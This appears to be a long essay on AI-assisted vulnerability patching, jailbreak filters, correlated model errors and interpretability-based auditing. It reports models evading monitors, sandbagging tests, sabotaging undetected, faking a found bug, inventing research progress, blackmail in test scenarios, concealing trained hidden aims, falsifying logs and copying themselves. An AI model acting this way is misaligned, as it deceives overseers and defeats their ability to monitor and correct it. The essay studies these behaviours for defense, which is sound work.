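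An honest prover may also have no good answer if her argument fails whenever any one of its many steps fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that she can win therefore applies only if she can find a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Without one, the method rejects her claim even if it is true. Their guarantee against dishonest provers does not require stability, but it holds only on average. Three of them found and corrected an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability.

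This is a sensible way for a defender to fail, since an unproven patch gets no credit. But many patches might fail the test, because one overlooked route can make a patch useless.

The method also needs an estimator that can do about as much computation as the prover. A trusted weaker model could act as the judge, but it would probably be outmatched as the estimator. That role would have to go to another strong model, which may be no more trustworthy than the prover. Debate relies on the two models competing, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

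### Writing patches quickly

Models can do more than judge. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a two-year competition for AI systems that find and repair faults without human help. The organizers planted 63 vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The results come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025):

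- **Faults found:** 54 of the 63 (86 percent), up from 37 percent in the semifinal a year earlier.
- **Faults patched:** 43 of the 63 (68 percent), up from 25 percent.
- **Time:** an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.
- **Cost:** about $152 for each competition task.

These totals combine the work of seven teams, so any single system may have fallen well short of them. The teams also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for such vulnerabilities. They spent about $359,000 on computing and language models, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The finalists then ran their systems on widely used open-source software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

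If a patch takes 45 minutes to write, that time would add little to an exposure window that lasts weeks. But the patch helps only if it removes the fault, and the usual test is to rerun the input that revealed the problem.

### Stopping the demonstration or fixing the fault

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI patches do more than stop the original demonstration of a fault. It uses 213 faults from 32 real C or C++ projects, all of which make the program crash somewhere other than where the mistake is. To stop models from repeating fixes they had seen in training, the researchers moved old faults into newer versions of the software and rewrote the surrounding code. They had reason for concern, since about a quarter of the patches that three AI coding agents produced on an older set of tasks closely resembled the ones human developers had written.

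Shen and colleagues ran 11 agents, including the top three systems from DARPA's final. A patch passed only if it stopped other inputs from triggering the same fault and made the program behave on harmless inputs as it did with a carefully checked human repair.

| Agent | Stopped the original demonstration | Stopped related attacks too | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
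| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

About one in six of the best agent's patches that stopped the original demonstration attack failed against a related one. In most of its other failures, the patch changed how the program behaved on harmless inputs. When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 a task, the best agent's success rate rose by only about two percentage points.

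One of their examples, from an earlier set of tasks, involves mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a Ruby program passes 14 or fewer values to a function, mruby stores them separately. If there are 15 or more, it should pack them into a list. A counting mistake in one part of mruby sometimes left 15 values unpacked. Another part handled any set of 15 values as a packed list, so it tried to read an ordinary value as a list and crashed.

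The human developers corrected the count. The AI agent instead added a check, at the point of the crash, that the value was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but other functions that read their values the same way could still crash. If the first value was a list, the program would pass the check and silently use the wrong data.

Of the best agent's 81 failed patches that stopped the original crash, 41 had this kind of incomplete check near the symptom. In another case, an agent stopped an overflow by deleting the whole feature that contained it. Shen and colleagues also reviewed by hand the patches from two leading agents that passed the tests, and found that about 7 percent still left part of the root cause in place.

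The faults were chosen because they were hard to trace, so agents would probably do better on an ordinary mix. But a defender would expect an exploit nobody could have anticipated to produce the same kind of fault, one that shows up far from its cause.

The password company 1Password got worse results in another test. Of 6,080 AI patches, 26 percent fixed the fault completely without side effects and 49 percent left at least one way to exploit it, according to eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*. The agents in this test could be given a wrong explanation of the root cause. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* acknowledges criticism that this and other conditions, such as cost limits, may have hurt the agents' performance. But defenders facing an unfamiliar exploit could easily start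 from a wrong explanation, so the condition is realistic for them.

### Attacking the patch

A defender can also use AI to look for attacks that a patch fails to block. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) assigns one AI agent to exploit a known fault and another to patch it. The first agent then looks for a different way to exploit the same fault in the patched program. If it succeeds, the second agent has to strengthen the patch until it blocks both attacks. A separate program runs each exploit and records whether it worked, so a false report from either agent does not affect the result.

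Iranmanesh and colleagues tried repeated rounds of attack and patching on 101 known vulnerabilities. In 41 percent of runs, the attacking agent found a new exploit after the patch had blocked the first one. They tested the finished patches on separate attacks that the agents had never seen. Patches from a single attempt blocked 78.1 percent of the attacks that the official human fix blocked, and patches from the repeated process blocked 84.7 percent.

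The gain was larger for attacks that got past the official fix. A single attempt blocked 42.1 percent of these, and the repeated process blocked 62.5 percent. Human developers had later closed 14 of the gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the first fix.

One such gap was in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives into a chosen folder. A malicious archive could write files outside that folder, so in 2016 the developers added a check that each file's location began with the folder's location. But the check compared the locations only as text. If the folder was called "target", an archive could still write files to a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL", because its name began with the same letters. In 2025 the developers changed the check to match the whole folder name.

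The developers in 2016 understood the attack and put the check in the right place, but they missed a variant that is simple to explain and test. A trusted model doesn't have to be more capable than the original attacker to find gaps like this, because it starts with a known fault and can try thousands of variations on it.

Iranmanesh and colleagues point out that when the attacking agent finds nothing, this shows only that this particular search failed. A stronger attacker might still succeed, as new attackers did against KataGo's retrained networks. A weak model's successful exploit is therefore good evidence that a patch is incomplete, but its failure to find one is much weaker evidence of completeness.

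### Learning from one example

A jailbreak gets a language model to give harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse. Developers have not managed to build a model that resists all jailbreaks. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers instead watch for successful jailbreaks and quickly block others of the same kind.

Their best method retrains a filter, a smaller language model that checks each request before the main model sees it. Given one example of a new type of jailbreak, a language model writes 1,000 similar ones, and the filter trains on these along with ordinary harmless requests. When they tested the method on six types of jailbreak, with one example of each, attacks of the same kinds succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and unseen variations less than 1/15 as often. For example, a filter trained on harmful requests written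 in simple ciphers also had to recognize requests in Morse code.

If half of all attempts had worked before retraining, at most about one in 480 would work afterwards, or one in 30 with the variations. One in 30 may still be too many if an attacker can keep trying. Peng and colleagues also prepared the variations in advance, so no attacker was searching for weaknesses in the retrained filter.

Producing more examples helped the filter a great deal. Using a more capable model to write them also helped the filter, but made little consistent difference to the other methods. These results are promising for trusted weaker models, which are cheap to run and can produce many examples.

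Rapid response relies on someone else to notice the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that developers can recognize a successful jailbreak afterwards from the model's output. This is reasonable when the output is instructions for something plainly dangerous, but would be less so if the harm were hidden in an answer that looked helpful. The method also needs an example whose important features can be copied by the model that generates variations for training the filter. If that model copied the wrong feature, the filter would learn to detect the wrong thing, even with thousands of variations.

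Later work has turned this into a continuing process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested an existing filter on 300 jailbreaks, made by disguising 100 harmful requests in three ways, and concluded that filters need to keep learning as attacks change. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter that does this in a working product. The filter has 1.7 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards, and has gone through six rounds of updates. In each round, three AI agents use a confirmed threat to produce the next version. The threats included new jailbreak techniques and kinds of harm the filter had not covered. A very small model can therefore keep learning about attacks it failed to recognize at first, but something else has to confirm each threat.

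### Models that miss the same things

A defender who doubts one model's judgement might ask a second, but this helps only if the two tend to make different mistakes. In the dispute over *AI 2027*, Demski warned that models trained in similar ways may tend to make the same ones.

Two accurate models will agree most of the time anyway, so agreement alone says little. Suppose each is right on 90 percent of questions and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent, so they will match on 82 percent by chance. Researchers measure how far their agreement goes beyond this:

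similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models match on 95 percent of questions, their similarity is (0.95 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.72. A score of 0 would mean their mistakes are unrelated, and 1 would mean they always fail together.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to account for which wrong answers models give and how confident they are. They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Models also gave higher marks to answers from models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model 67 percent of the time, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51 percent and the small Qwen model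 41 percent.

A weaker model can be a better supervisor if it has knowledge the stronger model lacks than if it has only part of the stronger model's knowledge. When Goel and colleagues trained a strong model on a weaker one's answers, the strong model improved most on tasks where the two differed most.

A model from another company may not provide much of that difference. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. *Hidden Clones* (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images and estimated that together they were worth fewer than three independent voters.

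Researchers disagree about how much a shared origin makes models' errors alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar errors in models from the same developer or with the same basic design, and *Hidden Clones* also found more similarity within families. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which asked small models to make rough numerical estimates, found no clear difference between related and unrelated models, all of which tended to err in the same direction on the same questions.

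These correlations can remove most of the benefit of a second opinion. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10 percent of faulty patches. If r is the correlation between their misses, then

chance that both miss = 0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9

If two checkers each overlook 10 percent of faulty patches, both would overlook 1 percent if their misses were unrelated and 2.8 percent if the correlation between their misses (r) were 0.2. At 0.77, the forecasting figure, both would overlook 7.9 percent, which is not much better than using one checker.

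Forecasts and picture questions differ greatly from exploits, but the patching results suggest a similar problem. All 11 agents in *PatchBench* failed on the same 67 of the 213 tasks. Given their individual success rates, they would be expected to fail together on fewer than one task if their failures were unrelated. Some of the 67 tasks were probably harder for every agent, and several agents used the same underlying model. Even a defender who tried all 11 agents would have had no correct patch for almost a third of the faults.

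Two similar models may both believe a false explanation, which is most dangerous when a model's opinion is the only check. A working exploit will still succeed when run, even if both models agree that it should fail. Defenders can therefore get more from adding a different kind of check, such as running the program, checking a proof or asking a specialist, than from adding another similar model. When defenders can rely only on judgement, a hostile model trained like the checkers has an extra advantage because it can test its explanations on similar models beforehand and keep the ones that fool them.

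## What interpretability can supply

Defenders who have a copy of an attacking AI model can examine the computation that produced its exploit, which they cannot do with a human attacker. Stevens, for example, had to infer Flame's collision method from four pairs of blocks. If interpretability worked well enough, an investigator could read the knowledge behind an exploit from the model's internals instead of rediscovering it. This would also be a different kind of check from asking a second model, which may have the same weaknesses as the first.

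A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and updates them through dozens of layers before it produces each word. These numbers are its internal activity. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, in ordinary language before they answer. Written reasoning is much easier to read than internal activity, but it is part of the model's output, so the model can leave things out of it.

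### The diamond in the vault

The simplest way to find out what a model knows is to train it to answer questions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this might fail in the cases that matter. It imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good.

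To predict that video, the AI has to account for the tampering that keeps the diamond on camera. Christiano and colleagues would like to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's work to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. If the reporter honestly answered "no", the owners could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked. In terms of the loop, the reporter would let defenders notice an attack they could not explain.

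People can only supply reliable answers for scenes they understand, so the reporter would have to learn from easy cases, such as clumsy thefts attempted by a weak AI. Two very different reporters could do well on these:

- A direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

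If people label 1,000 scenes correctly, both reporters score 1,000, so the scores give no reason to prefer either. If people mislabel five scenes, the human simulator still scores 1,000 because it reproduces their mistakes, but the direct translator scores 995. If a stronger AI then steals the diamond in a way that nobody could detect on camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe, as the owners already believed.

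More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on these sensors, because an AI that searches for plans that look good may find a way to fool each new one.

They show that this kind of training could fail, not that it usually would. They reject any method for which they can construct one plausible failure, but they think it reasonable to hope that a reporter trained on easy questions would stay honest on hard ones. A defender could not tell the two reporters apart by testing them on more questions with known answers. Interpretability might help if it could show whether an answer depends on the predictor's information about the diamond or only on what a person would see.

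### Reasoning that leaves things out

Investigators can also read what a model writes while it works, as METR's team did to learn what the Hugging Face agents were trying to do. This method became less reliable with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected as well.

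OpenAI's system card for Astra, a technical report on the model, defines monitorability as the extent to which written reasoning contains incriminating information about misbehaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor*, which quotes the card at length, reports that OpenAI measured monitorability both with and without encouraging the model to evade monitoring. The company's standard tests showed a decline, which the card calls "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

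A model can be harder to monitor without misbehaving more. OpenAI found that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra was hiding coded reasoning in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that it can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. But a defender who relies on the model's written reasoning now has less evidence about the misbehaviour that remains.

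Future designs may put less of the reasoning into words. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's looped transformer, a network that passes its data through the same layers repeatedly. This lets the model do more work before it writes anything. Several experts worried less about Astra than that other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard.

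OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their written reasoning. Internal activity is the obvious place to look, because a model must still compute any step it leaves out of its text.

### Words the model has not written

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method for turning internal activity into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. They measured how small changes in a layer's activity affect what the model is likely to say, at that moment or later, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is

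word scores = W × J × h

where h is the activity at one point in the text, J contains the average effects and W is the model's own final conversion from numbers to words. The highest-scoring words are those that this activity generally inclines the model to say, whether or not it says them on this occasion.

The method revealed several things that Anthropic's models had not stated. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, a model had to find a bug in an operating system's kernel. It failed, then decided to insert a bug and pretend to have discovered it. At the comma where it changed course, one of the method's top words was "panic". When the model wrote that it would "add" something, "fake" appeared, before the model had written anything that suggested deception. A defender who uses AI to look for vulnerabilities would want to know if a model was planning this.

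The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes another case, in which the attack was on the model itself. An auditor gave the model invented search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model ignored them and told the user about research progress that it had made up. Its internal activity at that point produced the words "fake", "injection" and "fraud". It had apparently recognized an attempt to manipulate it but told nobody. Developers who monitored internal activity for such words might notice some attacks that their models did not report.

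Neither list of words proves that the activity behind it affected what the model did. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by placing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company, where it read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 trials, but words such as "fictional" appeared in its internal activity. When the researchers removed the parts of the activity that corresponded to these words, the share of trials in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 percent to 3 percent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on recognizing the test, although it still refused on ethical grounds in most trials.

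A hostile model might try to keep revealing words out of its internal activity, but there is some evidence that this is difficult. Gurnee and colleagues told models to copy a sentence without thinking about a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In a test of 40 concepts, the forbidden one still appeared among the lens's top five words in nearly every trial. The models partly suppressed the concept with other prompts, however. They were also only following an instruction, and a model rewarded in training for evading the lens might do better.

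Gurnee and colleagues do not think their method is enough to monitor a model. They found that models can do routine processing without involving these words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to people adjusting their posture without thinking about it. A harmful behaviour that a model had practised enough might become equally automatic. The lens also lists words without showing how they relate. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a question about how many legs a spider has, or to several other thoughts.

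The most serious limit for exploits that nobody anticipated is that the lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Even "prompt injection", the usual name for an attack hidden in the text a model reads, comes out as two separate words. An exploit based on an idea that people lack might have no name. If someone in the 10th century could have read an air conditioner designer's thoughts this way, they might have seen "cold", "pipe" and "wind" and still not known about electricity.

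### Looking for an aim nobody has named

Defenders would like to find out before an attack whether a model has a hidden aim. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with an auditing game. They trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models supposedly score such recipes higher. It also concealed this aim from users. Teams then tried to discover the aim, some with access to the model's internals and others only by talking to it.

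Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to the same model. When someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words, although neither had anything to do with the question. Neither word appeared for a comparison model with no hidden aim. An older method, which assumes that every layer represents words in the same way, missed both words.

This is impressive, but Gurnee and colleagues already knew the aim and were counting those two words. Most of the other words on the list were ordinary, such as "chat", "assistant" and "bot". An auditor who did not know the aim would have had to guess which words mattered.

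Open-ended searches have been less successful. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator played the same game with tools for conversation, data analysis and interpretability. It found the aim in 13 percent of runs, often because it fixed on an early guess and stopped considering others. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. If the runs were independent, at least one of any four would succeed 43 percent of the time:

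1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43

Running more investigators would raise that chance further, but somebody would still have to recognize the right answer among the wrong ones.

A test with only one planted aim is limited. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 56 models trained to have 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation, and not to confess to them. An AI investigator examined each model repeatedly with different tools. It could always talk to the model, and it usually had one other tool.

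| Extra tool | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue plain text, using prompts from a second AI | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's next message, using prompts from a second AI | 53.2% |
| Start the model's answer for it, using openings from a second AI | 51.6% |
| Alter its internal activity to favour honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools get the model to produce text in settings where its training to conceal things may not apply, and they do not look inside it. Interpretability tools helped with some of the easier models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. On these, five such tools had an average success rate of 46.9 percent, compared with 40.2 percent without them. The tools made almost no difference for models that had learned from examples of the behaviour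 itself.

Even the best figure overstates how well the investigator did, because the investigator made ten guesses each time and any correct guess counted as a success. A company auditing a real model would have to follow up all ten.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but did not help the investigator. It sometimes barely used a tool, mistook noise for a signal, or had the right evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis from it. Outsiders failed in this last way for years with the DES tables.

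Models with planted aims may also be easier to catch than a model that developed a hidden aim by itself. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that some deliberately biased models stated their bias more often than others. The more often a model did so, the better an AI auditor could identify the bias from conversation alone, with a correlation of 0.79. The pattern was similar when the auditor also had interpretability tools. If this holds more widely, auditors will do worst with the models that reveal least in conversation, where they most need interpretability.

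### Teaching chess grandmasters a new idea

People already had words for all the hidden aims in these games. An exploit that nobody could have anticipated may depend on an idea that people do not have, in which case defenders would have to learn the idea as well as read the model.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, attempted both with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. The journal *PNAS* published the study in 2025. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, so that the activity moves further in that direction when more of the concept is present. To find a direction v, they searched for the one with the smallest total

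‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

that still fitted the positions in which AlphaZero seemed to use the concept. Keeping the total small makes most of the entries zero, which strips out irrelevant information. Because AlphaZero chooses moves by combining its network with a search through possible continuations, the researchers used both. They were looking for ideas that guide a sequence of moves.

The researchers first tested the method on concepts that chess players already know. When they strengthened the direction for one of these concepts inside the network, AlphaZero solved more puzzles about that concept. This is good evidence that the method can find information the program uses.

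The researchers then kept only the new concepts that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and that another program could learn from examples. They gave four grandmasters puzzles that illustrated these concepts, which they didn't try to describe in words. They then showed the grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions and tested them on new puzzles based on the same concepts.

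| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 52 after. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. All four saw the solutions, so there is no comparison group to show how much practice alone would have helped, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty. But the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

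One of the concepts combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop only to provoke a pawn move, then retreated. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to its final square, which looked more natural. But the pawn move weakened the black king, which in one line of play made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it. But learning did not always work. With another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson and missed it in another puzzle afterwards.

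The study supports the idea that some superhuman knowledge is learnable, in that people can grasp it once they have the right examples. It provides little evidence about how much superhuman knowledge is inexplicable. The researchers selected concepts that another program could learn, and they could have missed any that do not correspond to a single direction. They also chose some of the best players in the world because those players were the most likely to be able to learn the concepts.

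Defenders would have a harder time because chess concepts concern familiar pieces and fixed rules, and nothing rewarded AlphaZero for hiding what it had learned. To learn a new kind of exploit this way, defenders would need examples of it, a safe place to try them, and specialists who already knew almost enough to understand it. They would also have to extract the right idea from everything else the model had learned.

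### Locating KataGo's mistake

Interpretability may also help find the root cause of a known exploit, such as the loop trick that beats KataGo. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent until late in the game, and often corrected this estimate only one move before losing the loop.

Wang and colleagues looked for the mistake inside the network by comparing pairs of almost identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the loop but hardly affected the score and left the best next moves the same. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. Because the positions were otherwise so similar, any large difference in internal activity probably came from the loop.

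The network had about 10,000 channels, with 256 in each of its 40 blocks. Each channel holds one number for every point on the board. In layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board when the loop was complete. The same channels had changed in a version of KataGo trained on loop positions. The researchers also compared two positions in which the loop was already broken, and the difference disappeared, so these channels were probably responding to complete loops rather than to any moved stone.

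This greatly narrowed the search, from 10,000 channels to two or three, but the researchers did not claim to have found the root cause. The retrained network already differed noticeably from the older one by layers 21 and 22, so the channels in layer 26 might only be passing on an earlier mistake. Wang and colleagues suggested studying those channels further and perhaps intervening on them directly.

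These channels also could not confirm that a repair had worked. They had already changed in the retrained network, but new loop attacks still beat later versions, so a defender who took the change as proof of a fix would have stopped working on the repair too soon.

KataGo was also a favourable case for interpretability because the researchers had access to the whole network, knew the exploit, and could construct pairs of positions that isolated the exploit. A language model's developers could rarely change one word of a request and know that nothing else relevant had changed.

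### Who has the model

After an attack, a developer that has kept the model's weights and a complete record of what it read and wrote can run the same text through the model again and examine its internal activity. But the record has to be accurate, and some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face learned to falsify theirs. If investigators ran an altered transcript through the model, they would not reproduce the internal activity that occurred during the attack.

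Defenders also need the attacking model's weights. Hugging Face could not have examined the internal activity of the models that attacked it without help from OpenAI, which had the weights. A criminal group or hostile government would have no reason to help.

If the attacker used an open-weight model, the defender could download the same one, but would first have to identify it, and the attacker might have retrained it. A developer whose model had copied itself elsewhere would be better off, because the developer would still have the original to study. But the escaped copy could keep learning, and after enough further training it might use an exploit that the original does not contain.
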